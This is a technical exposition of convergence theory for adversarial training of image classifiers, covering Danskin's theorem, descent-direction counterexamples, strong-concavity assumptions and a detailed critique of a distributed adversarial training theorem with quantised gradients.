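When DynamiQ compressed gradients to an average of five bits per entry, a billion-parameter language model reached 99% of its uncompressed accuracy 40.8% faster than with 16-bit gradients on a 100 Gb/s network. DynamiQ's final accuracy was within 0.1% of the uncompressed result on all four tasks, while several rival methods stopped improving at lower accuracy.

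This is better evidence than a comparison with 32-bit gradients, and it shows that compression can help even on a fast network. But the experiments fine-tuned existing models on eight GPUs with very small batches, a setup in which Agarwal and colleagues would expect compression to help most. Neither *EDGC* nor *DynamiQ* reports on a commercial training run, so they don't show how much the largest developers rely on such methods. For adversarial training with large batches, the gain would probably be smaller, and the effect on robust accuracy is unknown.

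## What does it mean for robust training to converge?

Large batches and compressed gradients change individual weight updates, and convergence theory studies where a long series of these updates leads. This is hard to establish for adversarial training, even on one machine with exact gradients, because each update relies on an attack that may have missed the worst perturbation.

### The worst-case loss and its stationary points

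Once the attacker has maximised over perturbations, what remains of the min-max objective depends on the weights alone. For one image x with label y, and then for the whole data source, it is

$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y),\qquad \Phi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\phi(\theta)]$$

In most theorems, convergence means that the weights approach a first-order stationary point of the worst-case loss Φ, where the gradient of Φ is zero. The theorems usually give an upper bound on the squared length of this gradient, averaged over all T updates. If the average is small, the gradient was small for at least one of the networks produced during training, though not necessarily the last one.

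A stationary point can be a minimum, a saddle point or even a maximum, and the loss there may be high. For example, a network with several layers, no bias terms and every weight equal to zero gives all classes the same score for every image. Changing any one weight slightly has no effect, because the signal still has to pass through other layers of zeros, so the gradient is zero. With 1,000 classes the loss is ln 1000, or about 6.9, and no perturbation of the image can raise it. Training has fully converged, although the network classifies only one in a thousand images correctly. Random starting weights make this exact outcome unlikely, but the small networks that gave the same answer for every image in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues may have reached a similar point.

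### Danskin's theorem

To lower Φ by gradient descent, one has to differentiate a maximum. The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change, so it might seem necessary to differentiate through the whole attack. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s makes this unnecessary. It gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

$$\phi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} h\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

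Here S*(θ) is the set of perturbations that reach the maximum. If it contains only one, δ*, then φ has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at x + δ* with δ* held fixed.

An example with one weight θ and a scalar perturbation δ, both between −1 and 1, shows why. The loss is θδ − δ²/2. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ²/2, and its slope is θ. Differentiating the original loss with respect to θ while holding δ fixed gives δ, which also equals θ at the worst perturbation. The worst perturbation changes with θ, but the loss is flat in δ at its maximum, so this change has no first-order effect on the loss.

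The theorem has these conditions:

- The set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded, which is true of the ℓ∞ ball.
- For each fixed perturbation, the loss is differentiable in the weights, and this gradient varies continuously with both the weights and the perturbation.
- The perturbations in S*(θ) are exact global maximisers.

Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify training on the perturbations that PGD finds. They derived the corollary that if δ̄ is any maximiser and the loss gradient there is not zero, a small step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. They acknowledged that real networks violate the theorem's conditions, but the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in their runs, which they took as evidence that the method works anyway.

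### PGD finds only an approximate maximum

PGD can stop at a local maximum, and usually stops before reaching one. Danskin's theorem requires a global maximum, so strictly speaking it does not apply. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges this but uses the method anyway. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the theorem applies there and shows that the update lowers the loss against an attacker confined to that region. The loss could still rise elsewhere in the box of allowed perturbations.

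A perturbation can also have nearly the highest possible loss and still give a misleading gradient. Suppose two perturbations have losses of 5.0 and 4.9. The weight changes that would reduce these losses may point in quite different directions, and an attack that returns the perturbation with loss 4.9 does not reveal the other.

*Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem that requires only approximate maximisers and does not need concavity. However, the proof uses whole sets of approximate maximisers, while a run of PGD produces a single perturbation whose loss is not guaranteed to be close to the maximum.

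### ReLU networks are not smooth

Most image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the loss is not differentiable at some points. Mădry and colleagues argue that these points have no volume in the space of weights and that training will never land exactly on one.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a more general form of Danskin's theorem that covers non-smooth losses but still requires at least one optimal perturbation. If the attack finds only a poor perturbation, the computed direction can be zero when the true direction is not. One example is the loss max(θx, 0) with θ = 1 and an input x that the attacker can choose between −1 and 1. The worst input is x = 1, where the loss and its slope in θ are both 1. At any negative x, the loss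 and its slopes in θ and x are all zero, so PGD started there can't move and the weight doesn't change. ReLU therefore makes the problem of approximate maxima worse, even if training never hits a kink exactly.

### When several perturbations are equally bad

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false even for smooth losses and a perfect attack. If several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can increase the worst-case loss, no matter how small the learning rate is.

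Cevher (2023), one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a simple counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Dropping the term −δ²/2 from the earlier loss leaves θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every perturbation gives a loss of zero, so all of them are maximisers. An attack that returns δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1 with respect to θ. The corollary implies that lowering θ reduces the worst-case loss, but a step to −0.1 raises it from 0 to 0.1, because the attacker switches to δ = −1.

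In their proof, Mądry and colleagues show that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient, and wrongly conclude that it falls when they move the opposite way. That inference holds for smooth functions but can fail at a kink. For example, |θ| rises in both directions from zero.

In that example θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no direction could have helped. The same thing can happen when improvement is possible. Suppose perturbations A and B both have a loss of 5, and both losses are linear in two weights. The gradient is (3, 1) for A and (−1, 1) for B. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step against A's gradient cuts A's loss by 1.0 but raises B's by 0.2, so the worst-case loss rises to 5.2. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both losses.

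### Danskin's descent direction

Latorre and colleagues propose a method that looks for such a shared direction, called Danskin's descent direction (DDi). Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, describe its steps:

1. Run PGD from several random starting points to get M different perturbations of each image in the batch.
2. Compute the batch gradient for each of the M sets of perturbed images.
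3. Find the weighted average of these M gradients that has the smallest length, using weights that are not negative and add up to one.
4. Scale this average to length one and move the network's weights against it.

In the example with A and B, the shortest weighted average is a quarter of A's gradient plus three quarters of B's, which gives (0, 1). A step in the opposite direction lowers both losses equally. Each update requires M attacks and M weight gradients.

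On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on networks with smooth activations instead of ReLU and no batch normalisation, the setting their theory covers. DDi made robustness rise faster early on and was more stable. PGD training of ordinary networks with ReLU and batch normalisation still gave better results, which they say current theory can't explain.

Raina and colleagues, who include Cevher, later tried DDi on language models that classify movie reviews as positive or negative. It seemed to work extremely well against an attack called PWWS, which replaces words. But the DDi models were almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, which hides the small changes in confidence that an attack uses to find its way. Raina and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to make the confidence realistic, ran the attack on the rescaled model, and tested the resulting texts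 on the original:

| Training | Accuracy under direct attack | Accuracy under attack found on the rescaled model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, gradients scaled to length one | 53.03% | 21.36% |
| PGD, gradients scaled to length one | 64.45% | 25.20% |
| DDi | 61.07% | 23.08% |

Ordinary training without the scaling had an accuracy of 20.42% under direct attack, so nearly all of the apparent gain was an illusion created by scaling the gradients to length one in the last step of DDi, not by combining them. When Raina and colleagues trained with five or seven attack steps instead of three, the DDi models kept 28% to 31% accuracy after rescaling, slightly more than PGD training, so some of the benefit may be real. Text and image models differ, so this doesn't refute the CIFAR-10 results, but it is a good reason to check them with rescaled scores.

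### Do ties matter in practice?

Exact ties between perturbations with different gradients are rare in one sense, since they occur only at kinks of φ, which have zero volume in the space of weights. Near-ties seem to be common. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times on the same image, the runs reached similar losses but ended about as far apart as random points in the box. Cevher shows the same pattern in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* and concludes that the worst perturbation is typically not unique, although PGD runs can't establish an exact tie.

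When two perturbations give nearly equal losses, a step can lower the worst-case loss only if the learning rate is small enough. If the loss under perturbation B had started at 4.9 instead of 5.0, the step against A's gradient would have lowered the worst-case loss at small learning rates and raised it at rates above 0.05.

Training may also steer the weights towards ties. Consider a linear classifier with a weak feature whose average value is 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and an attacker who can shift it by 0.3. With a positive weight, the attacker can make the feature count towards the wrong class on average, and with a negative weight it does so even without an attack. The best weight is therefore zero, where no shift of the feature changes the output, so all shifts tie and the minimum of the worst-case loss is at a kink.

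Training on the same feature can fail to converge if the classifier retrains fully against the attacker's last move before the attacker moves again. When the feature's weight is positive, the attacker shifts the feature from 0.1 to −0.2, so the retrained classifier gives it a negative weight. The attacker then shifts it to 0.4, the weight becomes positive again, and the cycle repeats. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that such alternating best responses may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a simple model of robust and non-robust features. The game still has a single equilibrium, where the classifier is robust. Ordinary adversarial training takes only a small step between attacks, which avoids these large swings, so the result applies more to fully retraining on stored adversarial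 examples than to PGD training.

### Progress without descent

Cevher remarks that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice. The two-perturbation example suggests why. The table follows it for four updates at a learning rate of 0.1, with ordinary training always using the gradient of whichever perturbation is currently worse:

| Update | Ordinary training: loss on A | Ordinary training: loss on B | DDi: loss on both |
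|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Ordinary training takes a step in the wrong direction, and later steps correct for it. After four updates, both methods have the same worst-case loss.

This holds much more generally, and a short argument shows it. Suppose the attack returns a perturbation δ̂ whose loss is within e of the true maximum, and let g be the gradient of the loss there. Suppose also that the loss is L-smooth in the weights, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. Then for any other weights u,

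$$\phi(u)\;\ge\;\ell(u,\,x+\hat\delta,\,y)\;\ge\;\phi(\theta)-e+g\cdot(u-\theta)-\tfrac{L}{2}\|u-\theta\|^2$$

The left inequality holds because φ is the maximum over all perturbations, and the right one follows from smoothness. If some nearby u has a clearly lower worst-case loss, g·(u − θ) must be negative. A small enough step against g then brings the weights closer to u, even if it temporarily raises the worst-case loss.

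The underlying property is weak convexity, which means that φ becomes convex after adding (L/2)‖θ‖². *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) proves this without assuming concavity. Adding the term makes the loss convex in the weights for every fixed perturbation, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020) prove a convergence theorem of this kind in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*. They make the demanding assumption that every attack comes within e of the global maximum, which nobody can check for a deep network. After T steps of size proportional to 1/√T, the weights come close to a point where some average of the gradients at the worst perturbations is nearly zero. Their squared measure of the remaining distance from stationarity shrinks like 1/√T, down to a floor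 proportional to e. Ties between worst perturbations are therefore not a serious obstacle to convergence.

Without some such assumption, the general problem is very hard. Cevher cites a result that finding even an approximate local min-max point, where neither player can gain much by a small move, is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding Nash equilibria, and no efficient algorithm is known for its hardest problems. The result applies to smooth min-max problems in general, and a particular network may be easier.

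### Strong concavity and the penalty that secures it

Many convergence proofs avoid these difficulties by assuming that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. A function is μ-strongly concave if it curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as −(μ/2)‖δ‖². It then has exactly one maximiser on the box, and gradient ascent reliably finds it. Any perturbation with nearly the maximum loss is also close to the maximiser, so the gradient with respect to the model weights is nearly the same at both.

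The assumption also makes the worst-case loss smooth. In the one-weight example, subtracting (μ/2)δ² from θδ changes the worst-case loss from |θ| to θ²/(2μ) when θ is between −μ and μ. This replaces the kink at θ = 0 with a smooth curve of curvature 1/μ. A smaller μ increases the curvature, so the safe learning rate is lower.

Real networks don't satisfy the assumption. Mądry and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between different local maxima and found that it dipped in the middle, whereas a strongly concave function would rise there. Even a linear classifier violates the assumption, because its usual loss is convex in the input, so the worst perturbation is at a corner of the box.

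Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, secure strong concavity by changing the problem. Instead of a hard budget, the attacker pays for distance. In one common scaling, the new inner problem is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta)=\max_{\delta}\Big[\ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2\Big]$$

If the loss curves upward in the input by at most Lₓ and the penalty curves downward by γ > Lₓ, their sum is strongly concave with μ = γ − Lₓ. Lₓ exists only if the loss is smooth in the input, which rules out ReLU. Sinha and colleagues used smooth activations.

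The penalty has to be large when the loss is strongly curved, and a large penalty keeps the perturbed image close to the original. At the maximum, the slope of the loss equals γ times the length of the perturbation. If the slope never exceeds G, the perturbation's length is at most G/γ, which is less than G/Lₓ because γ is greater than Lₓ.

A linear classifier with two classes shows how restrictive this is. Let w be its weights and w·x its score for the correct class, with the usual logistic loss. The curvature is at most ‖w‖²/4, so γ must be larger than that. The penalised attack lowers the score by ‖w‖²/γ times the probability of the wrong class after the attack, and ‖w‖²/γ is less than 4. At the decision boundary that probability is one half, so an attack that reaches the boundary has lowered the score by less than 2. A score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%, so the attack cannot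 flip an image that the classifier gets right with more confidence than that. An attack with a hard budget can flip any image if ε is large enough.

### What the single-machine theorems guarantee

With the penalty, Sinha and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent approaches a stationary point of the penalised loss. The average squared gradient over T steps shrinks like 1/√T, down to a floor proportional to the attack's error. Their method also gives an upper bound on the loss when an adversary shifts the whole data distribution by a limited amount.

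Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, keep the hard budget and assume strong concavity inside each image's box. They measure the quality of an attack by what they call the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If v is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the perturbed image, then

$$c(\delta)=\epsilon\,\|v\|_1-\delta\cdot v$$

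where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. This is how much more the loss could rise within the box if it were linear. With a budget of 2, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a perturbation of (2, 1), the first pixel is already at its best value but the second is not, and c = 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. Moving the second pixel to −2 brings c to zero.

Under strong concavity, the squared distance from δ to the true maximiser is at most c/μ. The error in the weight gradient is proportional to that distance, so the theorem's bound cannot fall below a term proportional to c/μ. Wang and colleagues conclude that weak attacks are good enough early in training, and they lower the permitted c as training goes on.

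FOSC takes little extra compute because the attack already needs the same gradient. But without concavity, a low value doesn't show that the attack succeeded. In the ReLU example, PGD is stuck at a negative x, where the gradient is zero, so c is zero even though the attack has achieved nothing. The same happens in overconfident networks whose loss gradient rounds to zero.

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, study an algorithm that needs less computation because it takes only one step on the perturbation for each step on the weights. With equal step sizes, it can diverge. For example, if the loss is θδ and neither number is bounded, every pair of simultaneous steps moves them farther from the solution at zero. The paper proves that the algorithm converges under strong concavity if the step size for the weights is smaller than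 that for the perturbation by a factor of about κ², where κ is the ratio of the smoothness constant to μ. With noisy gradients, the proof also requires larger batches for stricter convergence targets. The algorithm carries perturbations over from one update to the next, whereas standard PGD training starts each attack afresh.

The table compares these rates. Here r is the length of gradient one is willing to accept, or the corresponding measure of near-stationarity when the worst-case loss has kinks:

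| Theorem | Assumption about the attack problem | Growth of the work as r shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | penalty larger than the curvature | 1/r⁴, with a floor |
| Wang and colleagues | strongly concave in each box | 1/r⁴, with a floor |
| Lin and colleagues | strongly concave | κ²/r² with exact gradients, κ³/r⁴ with noisy ones |
| Lin and colleagues | concave only | 1/r⁶ with exact gradients, 1/r⁸ with noisy ones |
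| Jin and colleagues | none on shape, but attacks within e of the global maximum | 1/r⁴, with a floor |

Halving r takes 16 times as much work if the work grows as 1/r⁴, and 256 times as much if it grows as 1/r⁸. Both rates are worst-case upper bounds, so real training may be much faster.

The bounds are also of little use for predicting the effect of large batches. The leading term in the theorem of Wang and colleagues is proportional to σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the gradient noise and T is the number of training steps. Making the batch six times as large for the same number of epochs divides both σ and √T by √6, so the term stays the same. But DAT's uncorrected runs lost more than six points of robust accuracy with this change. This is partly because the theorem requires a higher learning rate for the larger batch and also caps that rate. The theorem also concerns the gradient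 of the training objective, not accuracy on new images.

### Very wide networks

For very wide networks, there are proofs that adversarial training reaches a low loss and not just a stationary point. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, consider networks so wide that each weight barely moves during training. Such a network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, so its loss is nearly convex in them and gradient descent can't get stuck at a stationary point where the loss is high.

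Their proof does not require concavity or a guarantee that the attack finds the maximum. It treats training as a repeated game in which the network faces a new set of perturbed images at each step. By a standard result on such games, the network's average loss is almost as low as that of the best fixed weights nearby. Those weights do at least as well against the actual attack as against the worst one, so the trained network's loss under the training attack is within a small margin of the best possible worst-case loss. This guarantee does not cover stronger attacks, so a network trained with a useless attack would satisfy the theorem without being robust.

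Gao and colleagues can show that the best worst-case loss is close to zero only if the network's width grows exponentially with the number of input values, and an ImageNet image has about 150,000 of them. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to polynomial growth and covered ReLU. Both results rely on the weights staying close to their starting values, which poorly describes a ResNet-50 that learns useful features from ImageNet.

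### Low loss and few errors

Even a perfect minimum of the worst-case loss might not give the highest robust accuracy, because the perturbation with the highest loss isn't always one that changes the predicted label. Cevher gives an example with four classes. One perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.49 and a wrong class with 0.51, so the network makes a mistake. Another leaves the correct class with 0.26 and the others with 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the network is still right. The cross-entropy loss is 0.71 for the first and 1.35 for the second, so an attacker who maximises the loss chooses the second, even though only the first causes a mistake.

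BETA ("best targeted attack") instead searches for the perturbation that raises some wrong class furthest above the correct one, then trains on it with the usual loss. In Cevher's CIFAR-10 results, a network trained with ten-step PGD had a robust accuracy of 46.7% under the same attack at its best point in training and 39.9% at the end. The BETA-trained network went from 45.7% to 45.4%. Under Auto-PGD, the PGD-trained network fell only from 44.4% to 42.6%. Auto-PGD is the stronger attack, so final accuracy should not be higher under it than under PGD. This makes the size of the drop uncertain, but both tests show the decline that early stopping is meant to prevent. BETA avoids most of that decline, but it needs a separate attack for every wrong class, which would mean 999 attacks per image on ImageNet. Danskin's theorem also no longer justifies the training method, because the attacker and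 the network optimise different functions.

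## What does the convergence theorem for distributed adversarial training say?

Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for DAT with all its parts in use at once: several workers, imperfect attacks, layerwise steps and quantised gradients. Like most of the single-machine theorems, it limits the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss Φ over a training run. The short version is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)\|^2 \;=\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{MB}}+\min\Big\{\frac{d}{4^b},\frac{\sqrt d}{2^b}\Big\}+\varepsilon_{\text{inner}}\right)$$

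The notation O(…) means "at most a constant times this". The symbols have these meanings:

- T is the number of weight updates, about 12,500 in the ImageNet runs, and θₜ is the weights at update t.
- σ measures sampling noise: the gradient from a single image has a variance of at most σ².
- M is the number of workers and B the number of images on each, so MB is the total batch, 3,072 on ImageNet.
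- d is the number of parameters, 25.6 million for a ResNet-50, and b is the number of bits for each quantised level.
- ε_inner is the length of the error that an imperfect attack leaves in the weight gradient.

Only the 1/√T term shrinks as training continues. However long the run, the theorem's bound on the average squared gradient never falls below roughly the sum of the other three terms.

### What the theorem assumes

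The proof needs the following conditions:

- Φ is smooth in each layer's weights, with a smoothness constant Lᵢ for layer i, and cannot fall below some fixed value.
- No worker's gradient is ever longer than some number G.
- The loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, with constant μ. The weight gradient changes by at most L_φ times the distance the perturbation moves.
- Each worker's gradient is correct on average, apart from the attack's error.
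- The quantisation error in each gradient entry has a limited variance, which is true of DAT's quantiser.
- All h layers have the same number of parameters, d/h.

Deep networks do not satisfy the theorem's assumption of strong concavity. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by adding a penalty to the attack problem, as Sinha and colleagues did. The assumption of equal layer sizes is also unrealistic, since the convolution layers of a ResNet-50 have between about 4,000 and 2.4 million weights. A longer proof could probably handle unequal layers.

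### How the proof works

The first step, which Wang, Ma and colleagues also use, shows that a nearly optimal attack gives a nearly correct weight gradient. Under strong concavity, the squared error in the weight gradient is at most L_φ²c/μ, where c is the first-order stationary condition, their measure of attack quality. An attack that reaches c ≤ μ·ε_inner²/L_φ² therefore keeps the error to at most ε_inner.

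The published definitions of a good attack don't quite match this step. The main text requires a small gradient with respect to the perturbation, but that gradient is usually not small when the worst perturbation lies on the edge of the box. The definition in the appendix evaluates the gradient at the exact maximiser, so every allowed perturbation satisfies it. The proof uses the correct condition.

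The second step is a descent lemma. If gₜ is the average of the workers' gradients before quantisation, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)\cdot g_t]\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\Phi(\theta_t)\|^2-\varepsilon_{\text{inner}}^2-\frac{\sigma^2}{MB}$$

A small step against gₜ therefore lowers the worst-case loss on average, unless the true gradient is already small compared with the errors.

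But DAT passes gₜ through LAMB, which divides each entry by a running estimate of its size and then rescales the step for the whole layer, so a gradient that is correct on average can still produce a step that is wrong on average. Zhang and colleagues handle this by adapting an argument from *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019), which analysed LAMB without an attacker. They split the entries of the step by whether their sign is right. Entries with the right sign lower the loss, while each entry with the wrong sign raises it by at most ηc_u times the size of the corresponding entry of the true gradient, where η is the learning rate and c_u is the cap on the weight length in the layerwise rule.

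The sign of an entry can be wrong only if the error in the entry is at least as large as the true entry. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the average error divided by the size of the true entry. If the average error is 0.002, an entry of 0.01 has the wrong sign at most 20% of the time and an entry of 0.1 at most 2% of the time. A wrong sign does more damage on a larger entry but is also less likely there. Multiplying either bound by the size of the entry gives 0.002, so the bound on the expected harm depends only on the average error.

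The last step adds up the changes in loss over all T updates. The intermediate losses cancel, because (Φ₁ − Φ₂) + (Φ₂ − Φ₃) + … leaves only the first loss minus the last. This difference is at most Δ, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Dividing by T gives the full bound from the appendix, here without the optional loss on clean images:

$$\frac{\Delta}{\eta\,c_l\,C\,T}+\frac{\eta\,c_u^2\,\|L\|_1}{2\,c_l\,C}+2\varepsilon_{\text{inner}}^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{MB}+4\omega^2+\frac{\sqrt3\,c_u}{c_l\,C}\,\|\chi\|_1,\qquad C=\frac14\sqrt{\frac{h(1-\beta_2)}{G^2d}}$$

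Here c_l is the lower limit on the weight length in the layerwise rule, ‖L‖₁ is the sum of the smoothness constants, ω² is the expected squared quantisation error, and β₂ is the weight that Adam's running average gives to past squared gradients. The vector χ has one entry per parameter:

$$\chi_j=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_j^2}{MB}+\varepsilon_j^2+\omega_j^2}$$

where σⱼ², εⱼ² and ωⱼ² are that parameter's shares of the three squared errors, and ‖χ‖₁ is the sum of all the entries. This term is the total harm from wrong signs.

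With a learning rate proportional to 1/√T, the first two terms of the full bound both fall as 1/√T. A lower rate would increase the first term because training would progress more slowly, and a higher rate would increase the second because updates would overshoot.

### What more workers gain

Zhang and colleagues point out that M workers reduce the variance of the gradient by a factor of M, which they call a linear speed-up. But in the short version of the theorem, sampling noise appears as σ/√(MB), so using four times as many workers only halves this term. The 1/√T term does not depend on M.

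For a fixed number of epochs, going from one worker to six makes the 1/√T term √6 times larger and the sampling noise term √6 times smaller. Whether the bound improves depends on constants that nobody has measured for a ResNet-50. The theorem doesn't imply a linear speed-up in the usual sense, where M workers reach a given gradient in 1/M as many updates.

### How fast the batch must grow

For the whole bound to fall as 1/√T, the total batch MB must grow in proportion to T. In a remark on the theorem, Zhang and colleagues say that the gradient error falls as 1/√T if B grows in proportion to √T. That growth is enough for the term 2σ²/(MB), but the same noise also appears under a square root in χ, where it shrinks only as T^(−1/4). A later formula in the appendix contains the term σ/√(MT), which follows from the theorem only if B grows in proportion to T.

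The difference is large in practice. The table shows what it takes to halve the bound, assuming that the errors from the attack and quantisation shrink fast enough:

| Growth of the total batch | Bound falls as | Updates needed | Batch needed | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | stays above a floor | – | – | – |
| proportional to √T | T^(−1/4) | 16 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| proportional to T | T^(−1/2) | 4 times | 4 times | 16 times |

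For DAT on ImageNet, the last row would mean training for 480 epochs instead of 30, with 50,000 updates on batches of 12,288 images, to halve the squared gradient. Halving the length of the gradient would take 256 times as many images, compared with 16 times under the usual bound for SGD.

The other errors must also shrink as T grows. The attack's error has to fall as 1/√T, so the permitted value of c falls as 1/T. Quantisation needs about one more bit each time T quadruples.

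Yang You and colleagues' theorem for LAMB in ordinary training requires equally large batches, with the batch size set equal to T. The requirement therefore comes from the analysis of LAMB and has little to do with the attacker. They acknowledge that their rate for β₂ > 0, the setting used in practice, is slightly worse than for β₂ = 0, and they suspect that the true behaviour is better.

### Settings outside the theorem

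The full bound contains 1/c_l and c_u/c_l. The ImageNet experiments used c_u = 10 and c_l = 0, which makes the bound infinite.

This matters because a layer whose weights are all zero never moves under the layerwise rule, even if its gradient is large, so training can't reach a stationary point. Convolution layers probably never come close to having all-zero weights. If no layer's weights ever had a length below 0.5, the proof would work with c_l = 0.5, and c_u/c_l would be 20. A small positive lower limit in the code would solve the problem, and You and colleagues require one in their theorem.

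The experiments also differ from the theorem in several other ways:

- The proof sets the momentum weight β₁ to zero for simplicity, but the experiments used 0.9.
- The theorem needs a constant learning rate, whereas the runs divided it by ten three times.
- The proof covers only one-sided quantisation, so it does not apply to the two-sided runs.
- The runs used a small weight decay, which the analysis leaves out.

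None of these seems likely to make DAT diverge, and momentum probably helps, but the theorem does not cover the algorithm that produced the ImageNet results.

### How large is the bound for a ResNet-50?

The quantisation term in the short version equals the quantiser's error bound, which is about 20G² at 8 bits and 0.006G² at 16 bits, where G is the largest gradient norm allowed. The full bound multiplies this term by four.

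At 8 bits, the theorem's upper bound on the average squared gradient is therefore above 79G². This adds nothing to the theorem's assumption that no gradient is longer than G, which already means the average squared gradient can't be much more than G².

The small value at 16 bits is misleading because the short version leaves out the effect of quantisation on χ. In χ, the error appears under a square root, which turns 0.006 into 0.077, and is multiplied by a very large factor. With 50 layers and β₂ = 0.999, 1/C is about 90,000G. Even if c_l and c_u were equal, the guaranteed bound on the term with χ would exceed 10,000G².

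Even with full precision and perfect attacks, sampling noise alone would contribute at least about 2,800Gσ to the bound, so the bound could be informative only if σ were less than about 1/2,800 of G. Noise in the gradient of a single image is unlikely to be that small.

Worst-case bounds for deep networks are often this loose, though they can still show which quantities matter. But this theorem can't explain the measured accuracies, such as DAT-PGD's small loss of robust accuracy at 8 bits or its loss of clean accuracy at 16 bits. The experiments also don't test the theorem directly, because Zhang and colleagues report no gradient lengths.

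### One-step attacks

For a smooth and strongly concave loss, gradient ascent with a suitable step size reduces the distance to the maximum by a fixed fraction at every step. The number of attack steps therefore only needs to grow logarithmically with T for the attack's error to shrink as fast as the rest of the bound. DAT-PGD's four fixed-length steps have no such guarantee.

The theorem gives even less support to FGSM, which takes only one step. That step moves every pixel value to the edge of its allowed range, but under strong concavity, the worst perturbation can lie inside that range. If the worst change to a pixel value is 30% of the budget, plain FGSM uses the full budget and has no later step to correct the overshoot. The theorem still applies, but with an ε_inner that stays the same however long training runs.

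DAT-FGSM and DAT-PGD do equally well under AutoAttack on ImageNet, so this floor is not visible in those results. One-step attacks may be nearly exact with a budget of only two levels, since the loss is closer to linear over short distances. If so, FGSM works well because the loss is nearly linear, whereas the theorem assumes it is strongly concave.

### Compression without a floor

In ordinary minimisation, without an attacker, compressed training can keep shrinking the gradient towards zero. Xie, Ren and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Compressed Distributed Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Differential Privacy* for n machines that exchange compressed messages with their neighbours. For a smooth non-convex loss, the average squared gradient after T updates is of order 1/√(nT) + n/T. Ignoring constants, the second term becomes negligible once T is well above n³, which is only 216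 for six machines. After that, doubling the number of machines halves the number of updates needed to reach the same average squared gradient, which is a linear speed-up.

In their method, each machine keeps a running estimate of its own weights that its neighbours can also compute, and sends only the compressed difference between its actual weights and this estimate. As training converges, the difference shrinks, and so does the compression error. Their result does not require gradients to have a maximum length. They note that earlier methods in the style of QSGD, on which DAT's quantiser is based, also reach a rate of 1/√(nT).

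Other recent theorems allow harsher compression or fewer assumptions about the loss:

- Wang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Communication Compression Beyond Global Error Bounds for Distributed Nonconvex Optimization*, prove a rate of 1/√T for messages with one bit per entry. One uncompressed exchange at the start improves it to 1/T^(2/3). They assume exact gradients, so sampling noise plays no part.
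- *Quantized Adam with Error Feedback* (2020) proves a rate of 1/√T for Adam, whose direction LAMB uses, even with a biased quantiser.
- *Decentralized Stochastic Subgradient-type Methods with Communication Compression for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) studies losses with kinks, which DAT's smoothness assumption excludes.

Some recent proofs still show convergence only to a neighbourhood of a stationary point. In *Compressed Proximal Federated Learning for Non-Convex Composite Optimization on Heterogeneous Data* (2026), the size of this neighbourhood depends on the learning rate and the batch size.

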